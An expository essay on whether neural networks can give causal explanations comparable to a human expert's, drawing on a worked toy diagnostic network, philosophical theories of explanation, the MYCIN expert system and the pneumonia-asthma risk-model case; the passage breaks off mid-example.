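# Whether neural networks can give causal explanations comparable to a human expert's

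## What an expert's explanation contains and what a network's trace contains

A causal explanation is an account of what made something happen. Physicians, engineers and accident investigators give such explanations, and other people rely on them to decide what to do next. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Networks now read scans, score loan applications and, as language models, write fluent prose on almost any subject, including the causes of things. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether anything a network produces is a causal explanation in the sense that a good physician's account is.

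Suppose a 61-year-old woman is pale, short of breath on the stairs, and passing black stools. A blood test shows anaemia, a shortage of the pigment that carries oxygen. Her physician tells her that she has a slowly bleeding stomach ulcer, caused by the ibuprofen she has taken every day for five months for knee pain. He can also explain the mechanism. Ibuprofen blocks an enzyme that the stomach needs to maintain its protective lining, so acid reaches the tissue underneath and makes it bleed, and she loses iron faster than her diet replaces it. He has evidence against other causes, because a breath test found no *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium behind many ulcers, and an examination of the bowel found no tumour. The context fits too, since her blood count was normal before she started the drug. He would change his mind if her blood had not recovered two months after she stopped the ibuprofen,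 and would then look for a second source of bleeding.

He does not say all of this to everyone. He tells the patient about the tablets but probably not about the enzyme. A surgeon would want to know the ulcer's size and position but would not need to hear about the knee.

A simple example is a network with three weights and one offset, which can be worked by hand. It estimates the probability of a bleeding ulcer from two inputs. The first, *x*₁, is 1 if the patient takes ibuprofen daily and 0 otherwise, and the second, *x*₂, is 1 if her stools are black and 0 otherwise. A hidden unit, which sits between input and output, computes *h* = 2*x*₁ + 6*x*₂. (Hidden units usually also turn negative sums into zero, but *h* is never negative here.) The output unit computes *z* = 0.5*h* − 2 and applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

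For this patient both inputs are 1, so *h* = 2 + 6 = 8, *z* = 4 − 2 = 2, and the output is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. That list of operations is the computational trace, the complete record of how the program turned this input into this output. With a network this small, one can also write out every other case.

| Ibuprofen (*x*₁) | Black stools (*x*₂) | *h* | *z* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
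| 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

A reader can tell from these rows that the output is 0.88 rather than 0.27 because the input for black stools was 1. That input mattered more than the ibuprofen input, since switching it off lowers the output by 0.61, while switching off the ibuprofen lowers it by only 0.15.

The trace does not show the direction of causation. A bleeding ulcer turns the stools black, but nothing in the arithmetic shows that the ulcer causes the black stools rather than the reverse, and the largest weight in the network belongs to a symptom. The trace also does not show what would happen if the woman stopped taking ibuprofen. The fall from 0.88 to 0.73 compares two descriptions of a patient and does not predict the effect of a treatment. Iron tablets, for example, also turn stools black. If a healthy woman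 who takes no ibuprofen starts taking them, the output rises from 0.12 to 0.73, though her stomach is fine. Nor does the trace of a single run show why the second weight is 6 and not 3, since that depends on the training records.

This toy network was built without any medical knowledge. A network with thousands of inputs, or a language model trained on medical textbooks, might hold information about enzymes and iron tablets in its weights. The example shows only that a trace can be complete, and short enough to check on paper, without containing the physician's explanation.

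### Explaining the illness and explaining the verdict

The rows above explain the number 0.88 very well but hardly explain the ulcer. An explanation of the output is an account of why a system or person gave a particular answer, whereas an explanation of the world is an account of why something happened, such as why the woman is ill. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws nearly the same distinction. It separates the study of networks themselves from work on explaining a network's results for some task, such as medical diagnosis.

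The distinction applies to physicians too. Suppose this one thought of an ulcer at once because he had missed one the week before. His explanation of the illness may be right in every detail, but when he explains his diagnosis ("the tablets and the black stools pointed that way"), he may leave out the missed ulcer that prompted it.

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output. A plausible explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. "The output is high mainly because she takes ibuprofen" is plausible, since ibuprofen is a well-known cause of ulcers, but it is unfaithful because the stools moved the output about four times as far as the ibuprofen did. Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by how satisfying it feels. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson quotes the philosopher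 Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

Faithfulness can be defined more or less strictly. Someone who memorised only the last column of the table could reproduce every output of the toy network without knowing that it had a hidden unit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call that person's account behaviourally faithful, because its outputs match the network's. They reserve the term explanatory faithfulness for an account whose intermediate steps also match the values inside the network. Such an account would have to get the 8 right as well as the 0.88.

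### What philosophers have asked of an explanation

Since the 1940s, philosophers have argued about what makes a true description an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* begins the modern debate with Carl Hempel, who held that an explanation is a deduction. The event must follow from at least one law of nature together with the particular circumstances, so that anyone who knew these premises would have expected it. Where laws make an event only probable, as with recovery from a streptococcal infection after penicillin, Hempel required high probability instead. A good predictor comes closer to being an explainer on this account than on any of its successors. But a deduction can meet Hempel's conditions without being an explanation. Given the angle of the sun, the same law lets one derive the length of a shadow from the height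 of a flagpole, or the height from the length, yet the shadow does not explain the flagpole's height. The premises can also be irrelevant. If no man who takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones takes them, it follows that he will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Similarly, black stools are excellent grounds for expecting the ulcer but do not explain why it is there.

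Wesley Salmon first tried to repair the account with statistics, by counting a factor as explanatory when it changes the probability of the outcome. This solves the Jones case, since the pills don't change the probability of pregnancy among men. But the pattern of statistical dependence can be the same whether B causes both A and C, or A causes B and B causes C. Salmon therefore later argued that explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and interactions that led up to it. His test for a genuine process was whether it can carry a mark, as a scuffed baseball does when it stays scuffed in flight. A shadow fails this test because a mark made on it doesn't travel with it.

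The "new mechanists", a group of philosophers who work mostly on the life sciences, kept the interest in processes but also wanted an explanation to describe the parts of a system, their organisation, and the steps by which they produce the effect. A trial showing that a drug works does not supply this. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanism needs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) reports. Craver wants all the relevant detail, and regards the classic model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch because it did not specify the molecules that open and close the channels in the cell membrane. His critics answer that leaving things out can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens offers a procedure for doing so, which starts from the full physical account and removes or weakens every premise not needed to explain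 the event. For a broken window, this keeps the impact that broke it but drops the exact pattern of the cracks. A network's trace has all the detail Craver could want, but it describes how the network produced its number, not what happens in the stomach lining.

David Lewis set a lower standard in *Causal Explanation*. He argued that to explain an event, one need only give some information about its causal history, which is always enormous. A car crash has among its causes an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and each of these has causes in turn. Someone who cites the tyre and someone who cites the driver's upbringing need not disagree about the history. They may have picked out different parts of it because one wants to know what to repair and the other whom to blame. Information about what the history does not include also counts, so the physician's clear breath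 test belongs in his explanation. Lewis was willing to call the complete truth about an event's causal history "the whole explanation", but he thought it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey so much. A computational trace comes close to that ideal for the final moments before an output, but it lacks an expert's selection of the relevant causes.

James Woodward argues that one factor causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, where an intervention changes one factor from outside and leaves the rest of the system alone. An explanation must therefore let its audience work out how the outcome would have differed had the cause been different. Woodward calls these "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Jones would still not get pregnant if he stopped taking his pills, so the pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant. Some relationships also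 hold under a wider range of changes than others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Hooke's law correctly describes the pull of a spring over a range of extensions but fails when the spring breaks. Woodward's test distinguishes explaining the toy network's output from explaining the woman's ulcer. The table gives the right output whenever someone changes the network's inputs, but changing the colour of her stools with iron tablets does not change her ulcer.

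Bas van Fraassen thought the search for a theory of explanation had started in the wrong place. He held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that context determines both the contrast and what sort of answer is relevant. Someone who asks "Why is this conductor warped?" may want to know why this one is warped rather than that one, why it is warped now rather than yesterday, or what the shape is for. In van Fraassen's best-known example, a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow also explains the height, because the designer wanted a shadow of exactly that length. One can object that the designer's wish, which came before the tower, was the cause, rather than the shadow. *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (Salmon and Kitcher, 1997) objects more generally that if context alone settles what is relevant, anything can explain anything, and that once van Fraassen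 adds limits to prevent this, the traditional problems return.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 review by the computer scientist Tim Miller, draws on psychologists' studies of how people explain things to one another. It concludes that people's explanations are contrastive, meaning that they answer "why this rather than that?", often with the "that" left unspoken. They are also selective, because the speaker picks one or two causes out of a long history, and social, because the speaker fits the account to what the listener already knows and wants to know. Miller also found that citing a cause usually satisfies people better than citing a probability. The physician does all of this without thinking about it. The trace has none of these features, although a person reading the table can supply a contrast by comparing two rows.

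These habits don't show that an explanation is true, because a swindler's explanation can have all of them. They may also be related to one another. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) derives several hallmarks of explanation from the ordinary dynamics of conversation and the assumption that "why" and "because" convey that one thing depends on another, typically as effect on cause. If that is right, a system with correct information about what depends on what and some skill at conversation would need nothing more to produce many of the hallmarks. A system with only the conversational skill would produce accounts that have the right form but aren't based on such information.

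### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the present mathematics of causal reasoning, sorts questions about what depends on what into three levels. He argues that information from a lower level is not enough by itself to answer questions at a higher one.

Questions of association are at the lowest level. One example is how common bleeding ulcers are among patients with black stools. Counting records gives the answer, which is an ordinary conditional probability, P(ulcer | black stools). The toy network's 0.88 is an estimate of this kind.

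Questions of intervention are about what happens if somebody acts, such as whether the ulcer will heal if this woman stops taking ibuprofen. Pearl writes the probability as P(healing | do(stop ibuprofen)) to distinguish it from the healing rate among people who happen to have stopped. Those people may differ from the rest in other ways, and the comparison is then confounded, meaning that a third factor, or the way physicians treated or selected the cases, creates a misleading association. A randomised trial avoids this by choosing at random who stops.

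Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular past case, such as whether this woman, who took ibuprofen and developed a bleeding ulcer, would have avoided the ulcer if she had not taken the drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes theories that explain the meaning of "A caused C" through sentences of the form "If A had not occurred, C would not have occurred". Even a perfect trial may not settle whether such a sentence is true. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people on ibuprofen develop an ulcer, against 5 of every 1,000 without it. At most 5 of the 20 would have had an ulcer anyway, so the chance that the drug made the difference for any one of them, knowing nothing else about her, is at least 15 in 20, or 75 per cent. It could be as high as 100 per cent if the 5 are different people whom ibuprofen would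 somehow have protected. The trial can't determine where in that range the chance lies, but the physician can narrow it with what he knows about stomachs in general and this patient's in particular.

Language models do not fit neatly into this scheme. Their training text includes reports of trials and many causal claims, so a model can repeat an answer from the second or third level without having worked it out from data. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can also reach such answers in unfamiliar cases.

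### Three readings of the gap

There are three ways to understand the difference between the physician's explanation and the network's. A person may accept one of them for explanations of the world and another for explanations of the output.

On the complexity reading, a network's account differs from an expert's only in being too large and detailed to follow. Its supporters can point out that nothing about a network is hidden. Thompson observes that every parameter and every activity is open to inspection, and reports a proposal by Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording that any meaningful understanding of a network must compress into an amount that a person can take in, such as a textbook. The reading gains further support from what Salmon called the ontic conception of explanation, on which explanations are structures in the world before they are statements about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi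 apply that conception to networks: the internal computation already is an explanation of the output, and researchers have to extract it. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the causal mechanisms inside trained networks. They concede that it depends on an unproved conjecture, that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new cases. Evidence for the complexity reading would be a short account, drawn from a large network, that correctly predicts what happens when researchers alter the network's internal values. For explanations of the world the account would also have to contain the causes that an expert would cite. Evidence against it would be more cases like the toy network, where a person can follow every step and the cause is still missing. (Whether sheer complexity could ever prevent something from having an explanation is a further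 argument, which the case of a language model doing addition brings to a head.)

On one reading, a network's account differs in kind from an expert's, because it lacks something that no amount of simplifying would supply. One version of this view concerns explanations of the network's output. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) examines attention, a component that gives more weight to some words of a text than to others and that many researchers had taken as a guide to a network's reasons. In earlier experiments, researchers had scrambled those weights, or set most of them to zero, and often got the same output. The paper's argument relies on Woodward's requirement that an intervention change only one thing.

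Grimsley and colleagues conclude that a network can yield only non-causal explanations where no such surgical change is possible. Their case concerns only attention, and Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter disputed the experiments behind it, showing that some of the tasks were so easy that attention made no difference. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that in neural networks in general, a researcher can intervene at any point and as precisely as she likes.

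Another version of the view that networks and experts differ in kind is that a network trained on associations in the world learns only associations, as the toy network illustrates. If networks that predict well failed on questions about interventions and counterfactuals, even when the problem was small and the answer short, that would be evidence for this version, especially if larger and better-trained models failed too. Reliable success on new causal problems, which a model could not have copied from its training text, would be strong evidence against it.

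On the standard reading, the size of the gap depends on which standard of explanation one applies, and to whom. Thompson comes close to this view in remarking that "black box" is relative to a goal or a query. The toy network is transparent to someone who asks about its output and useless to someone who asks about the stomach. It would support the reading if the same system met an engineer's needs but not a patient's. It would support it more if human experts, under the tests of faithfulness that critics apply to networks, gave unfaithful accounts of their own verdicts about as often as networks do. It would weaken the reading if networks fell short of experts under every standard that anyone had a serious reason to use. Defenders of the reading also face the objection to van Fraassen, since they have to say which standards are serious, and why.

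## MYCIN: a medical program that could recite its rules but not justify them

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. It worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended antibiotics. Its builders wrote down experts' knowledge as about 450 rules, and MYCIN used no neural network and learned nothing from data. The program could print any of its rules in English. A present-day medical language model is roughly the reverse, because it can write a fluent justification but nobody can simply read the steps it follows.

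MYCIN gave good medical advice, but its explanations lacked things that any teacher of medicine would want. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, cites several formal evaluations of the advice, including one in which infectious disease experts compared prescriptions blind. MYCIN's designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, also wanted it to explain itself well, since they believed that physicians would not accept advice without reasonable explanations. Excess detail was not the reason its explanations fell short, so making them shorter and easier to follow would not have made them as good as a physician's.

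### How MYCIN explained its questions

Each rule links conditions to a conclusion and gives that conclusion a certainty factor, from −1 (known to be false) to +1 (known to be true). Under Rule 9, for example, if an organism is gram-negative (a matter of how it takes up a laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a certainty factor of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To find the organism behind an infection, it collected every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity. The conditions of those rules became new goals, for which it collected further rules, until it reached facts that only the physician could supply. It then displayed a question on the screen. As it went, the program stored a computational trace in the form of a tree, which recorded each goal, the rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded.

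*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two commands that turned the tree into sentences. When a physician replied to a question with WHY, the program showed the goal one level up and the rule that connected it to the question. HOW went down the tree and listed the rules that had established a fact, or answered "You said so" if the physician had supplied it. The rules used only about 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate a new rule without anyone writing an explanation for it.

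Clancey's main example is rule 543, the steroids rule. It has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

In a consultation that Clancey reprints, MYCIN's twenty-third question is whether the patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types WHY three times. The first reply gives rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The second gives rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. The third gives rule 543 and lists the three conditions MYCIN has already established.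 The user then answers no to the original question, which rules out steroids and stops rule 543 from applying. When the user later asks whether MYCIN had considered steroids, it can retrace the whole chain.

These replies are strictly faithful, because the rules on the screen are the ones the program ran. A physician can also follow them easily. But the three rules have different justifications. Rule 343 depends on what the words mean, since immunosuppression is one way of being a compromised host. Rule 395 goes from effect to cause, because steroids suppress the immune system, so a patient whose immune system is intact has presumably not had them. Rule 543 goes from cause to effect, from the drug to the infection. All three appear as "if" and "then", and MYCIN's rule language had no way to label the difference. The toy network's arithmetic also hid the direction of causation, but MYCIN's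 rules hid it even though they were displayed in English.

### What the rules could not teach

William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach medical students the experts' knowledge in MYCIN's rules by discussing cases with them. He was surprised to find how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. The application had looked routine because MYCIN could already explain itself.

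MYCIN could show a student rule 543, which links steroids to *E. coli*, but it could not explain the link. A physician could explain that steroids impair the immune response, leaving the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body, including *E. coli*. MYCIN contained none of this reasoning, nor even an explicit statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Randall Davis, who had developed the explanation commands, knew that WHY could only report which rule needed a fact and what that rule concluded.

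MYCIN also could not justify the order of its questions. It always established that an infection was meningitis before it considered whether the meningitis was bacterial. This order is sensible because it goes from the general to the particular, but the people who wrote the rules had expressed it only by listing one condition above the other, so the program had no record of the reason for it.

There was sometimes no medical reason for the order of MYCIN's questions. The program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so rule 535, on alcoholism, came before rule 543, on steroids. A faithful answer to "Why did you ask about alcohol before steroids?" would have been that 535 is smaller than 543. That answer is easy to understand and fully explains the program's behaviour, but it involves no medical reasoning.

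Readers could even mistake a condition within a rule for medical evidence when it was there for another reason. Rule 535 requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. Its author added the age condition so that MYCIN would not ask the physician whether a child was an alcoholic, since people assume that children are not.

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge under three headings, which he called strategy, structure and support.

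| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | For the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The plan that puts goals and questions in order | Look for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses |
| Structure | The classifications that let the plan find the relevant rules | Steroids are one of the medications that compromise a host; some causes of bacterial meningitis are unusual ones |
| Support | The facts that justify the rule | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria already in the body can cause an infection |

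Much of the strategy and structure was implicit in the program, in the order of conditions or in the same three opening conditions repeated in 40 rules. Clancey could work it out with many hours of help from the original authors. He could not recover the support this way, because the authors had never put it in the program. No amount of studying the printout would have produced the sentence about the immune response, so the complexity reading does not explain this part of the gap.

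Not every rule needs such support. Clancey found that many rules rest on a definition, the identifying properties of an organism, or common knowledge, such as the fact that male patients are not pregnant. Stating that basis is enough to justify these rules, but rules that rest on a causal process need further justification.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey started this work because a rule about an antibiotic puzzled him: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. In April 1975 he wrote an essay asking why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but had no idea why the rule was correct.

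The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

tetracycline given to a young child → the drug binds in growing bone → the permanent teeth discolour → an undesirable change to the body → don't prescribe tetracycline

The first steps are chemical and physiological, and the last are social, since blackened teeth count against a drug only because people mind having them. MYCIN could correctly withhold tetracycline from every young child without representing any of these steps.

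Knowing the causal chain behind the rule matters in unusual cases. A physician who knows it can see that tetracycline won't kill the child but the infection might, so she may decide to accept the stained teeth. "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it", Clancey writes. In Woodward's terms, she can use the chain to work out what would happen if things were different, which she couldn't do from the rule alone.

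Clancey's second example is a real one. People in the San Francisco Bay Area developed a form of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, an organism associated with California's San Joaquin Valley, though they had not travelled to the valley. Freak winds had carried the organism to them. MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed these cases, but a human expert could have, because the disease process was normal and only the route of exposure had changed.

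Clancey could see no natural place for a causal explanation to stop. The tetracycline chain soon leads into the theory of chemical bonding, which few patients or physicians want. He concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already accept, and that this often means giving a more general idea instead of more molecular detail. For example, one rule says that a very low white blood cell count suggests *E. coli* and two similar bacteria. The rule makes sense to a student who is told that a low count is a form of weakened immunity, and that people with weakened immunity catch infections from organisms already in their bodies.

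A familiar idea can help people remember a rule even if it is false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited this explanation, but Clancey still thought it worth teaching as a memory aid.

When Clancey interviewed physicians and asked them to justify rules that they believed and followed, they too very often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had gone through. This was his impression, and he gives no counts. He thought that experts mostly associate findings directly with a diagnosis, much as MYCIN's rules do, and use causal reasoning to check that everything fits or to explain something odd. For example, if a bacterium that normally lives in the mouth turns up in the heart, a physician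 wonders how it got there and asks about recent dental work.

Like the physician with the missed ulcer, these experts might explain an illness correctly without reporting how they had reached the diagnosis. MYCIN gave an exact account of how it reached a conclusion, but its only explanation of why the patient was ill was the association itself. Experts also make jumps like MYCIN's from steroids to *E. coli*, but they can work through the steps they skipped, sometimes haltingly, and notice when the rule doesn't hold.

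### Adding the missing knowledge

Clancey considered rewriting the rules in causal terms but decided against it as a way of making diagnoses. A physician usually can't observe how a bacterium entered the body or which way it travelled, and often infers the route only after making the diagnosis. If the rules had required this information first, the program would have been unable to proceed. The causal knowledge had to exist alongside the diagnostic rules, even though this meant some repetition.

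To illustrate this, he wrote a small program around a four-step script for a bacterial infection: the organism enters the body, reaches the site of infection, multiplies, and produces symptoms. The program restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the script. For the rule that links alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that an alcoholic is a compromised host. The reader had to know the rest, including that *Diplococcus* lives in everyone's throat and reaches the brain's membranes through the blood. Lewis would have accepted this, since he held that an explanation need only supply part of the causal history.

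NEOMYCIN, a reorganised version of MYCIN, dealt mainly with strategy. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger separated the plan of diagnosis from the medical rules and wrote it as general instructions, such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them", so the program could print the plan when asked. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives the example of a user who asks why it matters whether a patient has been in hospital recently. MYCIN would have displayed a rule, but NEOMYCIN responded that it was looking generally into the patient's medical history to round out its information, and that there were still general questions that could help with the diagnosis.

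Making the strategy explicit let NEOMYCIN explain what it did, but did little to help it explain the disease. Clancey compared NEOMYCIN with five other programs, from chemistry, speech recognition, mathematics, genetics and medicine, and found that none of them used the facts that justified its rules while it reasoned. The order of some of NEOMYCIN's general instructions was also arbitrary, because nobody had a theory of what it should be.

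In *XPLAIN*, William Swartout (1983) compared programs like MYCIN to a cook who follows a recipe perfectly without knowing what the baking powder is for. He argued that the people who write such programs know the reasons for the rules but leave them out because the programs run just as well without them. His solution was to have a second program write the first one and record the reasons behind it.

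He tried this on a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Too much digitalis can make other parts of the heart compete with its natural pacemaker and set off a dangerous rhythm. Low potassium or high calcium in the blood raises the same risk, so patients with either need less of the drug. XPLAIN stored causal facts like these separately from general methods for choosing treatment. An automatic programmer combined the two into the dosing program and recorded how it had done so. Users could then find out why the program lowered a dose, as well as how.

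A justification of this sort states a causal fact that helped to produce the instruction, unlike a comment that somebody has attached to a rule. It therefore describes the program's design accurately as well as explaining something about the heart. It was still only as good as the facts people had entered. Swartout considered XPLAIN's explanations better than those of the older digitalis program, but he knew of one kind of question that XPLAIN did not address. In the spring of 1979 he had watched medical students and fellows use the older program and had answered their questions himself. One asked whether "stable" kidney function meant normal function, because the patient's kidneys were abnormal but not getting worse. Answering that requires some understanding of how the listener has interpreted the word, which causal facts about kidneys do not provide.

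*Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Jerold Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype that stores causal chains and selects which links to show to suit the user's expertise. One chain, which their *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* sets out in full, leads from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones. Every concept in the chain has a score for complexity and another for importance. The user enters a level of expertise from 1 to 10, and the program normally shows the concepts whose complexity lies between that number and two points above it. It always shows the two ends of the chain, and it adds any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's level.

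A user at level 3 learns that the overactive gland raises the calcium in the blood, and that this causes the stones. A user at level 6 learns that the gland stimulates the cells that break down bone, the bone releases calcium into the blood, and the calcium passes into the urine and forms stones. Blood calcium has a complexity of only 3, so it would normally be left out at level 6, but it stays because its importance is 8. The chemical messenger cyclic AMP, with a complexity of 9, appears in neither version.

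The prototype also marked the direction of causation, which MYCIN's rules had left out. In one example, the fluid around a fetus has a high level of bilirubin, a product of broken-down red blood cells, which suggests that the fetus's blood cells are breaking down. Asked why, the program explained how the breakdown raises the bilirubin level. It added that inferring breakdown from high bilirubin is less certain, because the mother's blood can also raise the level if it gets into the fluid after an injury or an earlier test.

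By this point a program could select causes and adjust an explanation to its audience, as Miller later found people do. It did so with simple arithmetic on numbers its builders had chosen by hand, and the user had to type questions in a fixed format. The causal chains were also simplified. The one for kidney stones leaves out the gland's effect on the kidney, which lowers calcium in the urine and so works against stone formation.

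These repairs show that MYCIN lacked something simplification could not supply, but only because nobody had written it in. Once people added causal facts in a usable form, programs could use them to give causal explanations. MYCIN's failure is therefore no reason to think that computer programs in general can't explain an illness. It leaves open whether a system that has to learn the causal facts for itself, from examples or text, will succeed.

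### From objective proof to design rationale

Clancey later thought he had misdescribed what was missing. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) recalls that he and his colleagues had thought of a rule's support as an objective record of why the rule is correct. They had imagined that knowledge was stored in experts' heads, and that programmers wrote it down and passed it on to users like priests handing down commandments. In 1975 he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

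Clancey proposed calling a justification a design rationale instead. An engineer's design rationale records why a part has its shape, and especially what made the previous version unsuitable and for what use. On this view, the case for a rule depends on its purpose and the circumstances, and people can construct any number of arguments for or against it. Students would therefore need to learn more than the facts beneath the rule, and Clancey wanted them to know who had drawn up a classification of diseases, where physicians disagreed about it, and when it would be misleading. He regretted not having given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find cases it got wrong and explain why. He also faulted his earlier paper for treating explanation as something a program delivers to a user, when people who seek an expert's advice usually work out with the expert what the problem is.

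Causal claims are matters of fact. Tetracycline either binds in growing bone or it doesn't, and the story about bacteria eating glucose was wrong however many students it helped. But the chemistry alone does not justify the advice "don't prescribe tetracycline". Someone also has to judge that stained teeth are worse than whatever the child loses by going without the drug, and that judgement changes with the severity of the infection and the available alternatives. Two experts could agree on every causal fact and still justify the rule differently, or disagree about whether to follow it. There is therefore no single expert explanation of the rule against which to mark a program's account. An examiner can check whether the causal claims are true, but to judge whether they are the right ones to give, he has to specify who is asking and what decision depends on the answer.

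## Pneumonia risk: why asthma appeared to lower the risk of death

MYCIN lacked the reasons behind its rules because nobody had typed them in, whereas a program that learns from patients' records can pick up only what the records contain. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project compared several learning programs on pneumonia, a lung infection, but declined to try the most accurate one on real patients. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who had trained models for the project as a graduate student, returned to it two decades later with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

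The project aimed to estimate the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and it is safer because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The researchers compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the neural networks scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. On a second dataset the networks led by only about 0.02. The project chose logistic regression despite its lower scores.

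The reason came from a third program, which was less accurate than the networks but printed what it learned as readable rules. One of these rules was "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)", which meant that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

The researchers asked the doctors on the project about the pattern. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought it was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals had probably admitted asthmatic patients at once and sent some straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Fast, aggressive treatment had worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients.

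This is the kind of causal explanation an expert gives. It is only a few sentences long, and it was an educated guess. The 2015 paper omits the "probably" and reports the admissions to intensive care as fact. But none of the 46 features it lists for the second dataset records what treatment a patient received, so nobody could have confirmed the doctors' explanation from those records alone.

Nobody found the asthma rule inside a neural network. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the networks had "certainly" learned it, because the networks were trained on the same data as the rule learner. They report no test of this, though a simple one would have been to switch the asthma entry in each patient's record and see whether the networks' predicted risk changed. The inference is safe, since logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight.

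The researchers knew they could fix the asthma problem in a network by retraining it without asthmatics, deleting the asthma input, or relabelling the asthmatics as though they had died. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a network might predict a lower risk for them and recommend sending them home. In the logistic regression, by contrast, anyone could find the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

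The complexity reading fits this part of the story well, because people noticed the pattern only once a program had written it as a rule they could read. But the rule did not include the reason asthmatics survived, so they had to ask the doctors.

### Two explanations for the same records

An invented example shows why the answer could not have come from the records. Suppose a hospital has treated 10,000 people for pneumonia, 1,000 of whom have asthma. Its doctors send every patient with asthma to intensive care and give everyone else ordinary care. Of the patients with asthma, 50 die (5 per cent), and of the other 9,000, 990 die (11 per cent).

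A very small network can learn this pattern perfectly. Its input, *a*, is 1 if the patient has asthma and 0 if not. Training on these records would lead to roughly *z* = −2.09 − 0.85*a*. The computational trace has two steps: the network calculates *z*, then applies the logistic function, which gives 0.11 for a patient without asthma and 0.05 for a patient with it. "The risk is 5 per cent rather than 11 because the asthma input is 1" is a faithful, contrastive explanation of the second output, and anyone can check it by changing the input to 0.

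Suppose the hospital wants to use the network to decide which patients to treat less intensively. The hospital needs to know how many asthmatics would die with ordinary care, and the table gives two possible answers.

| Patients | Died, as treated | Would die with ordinary care, if asthma is dangerous | Would die with ordinary care, if asthma is protective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) | 70 (7%) |
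| 9,000 without asthma | 990 (11%) | 990 (11%) | 990 (11%) |

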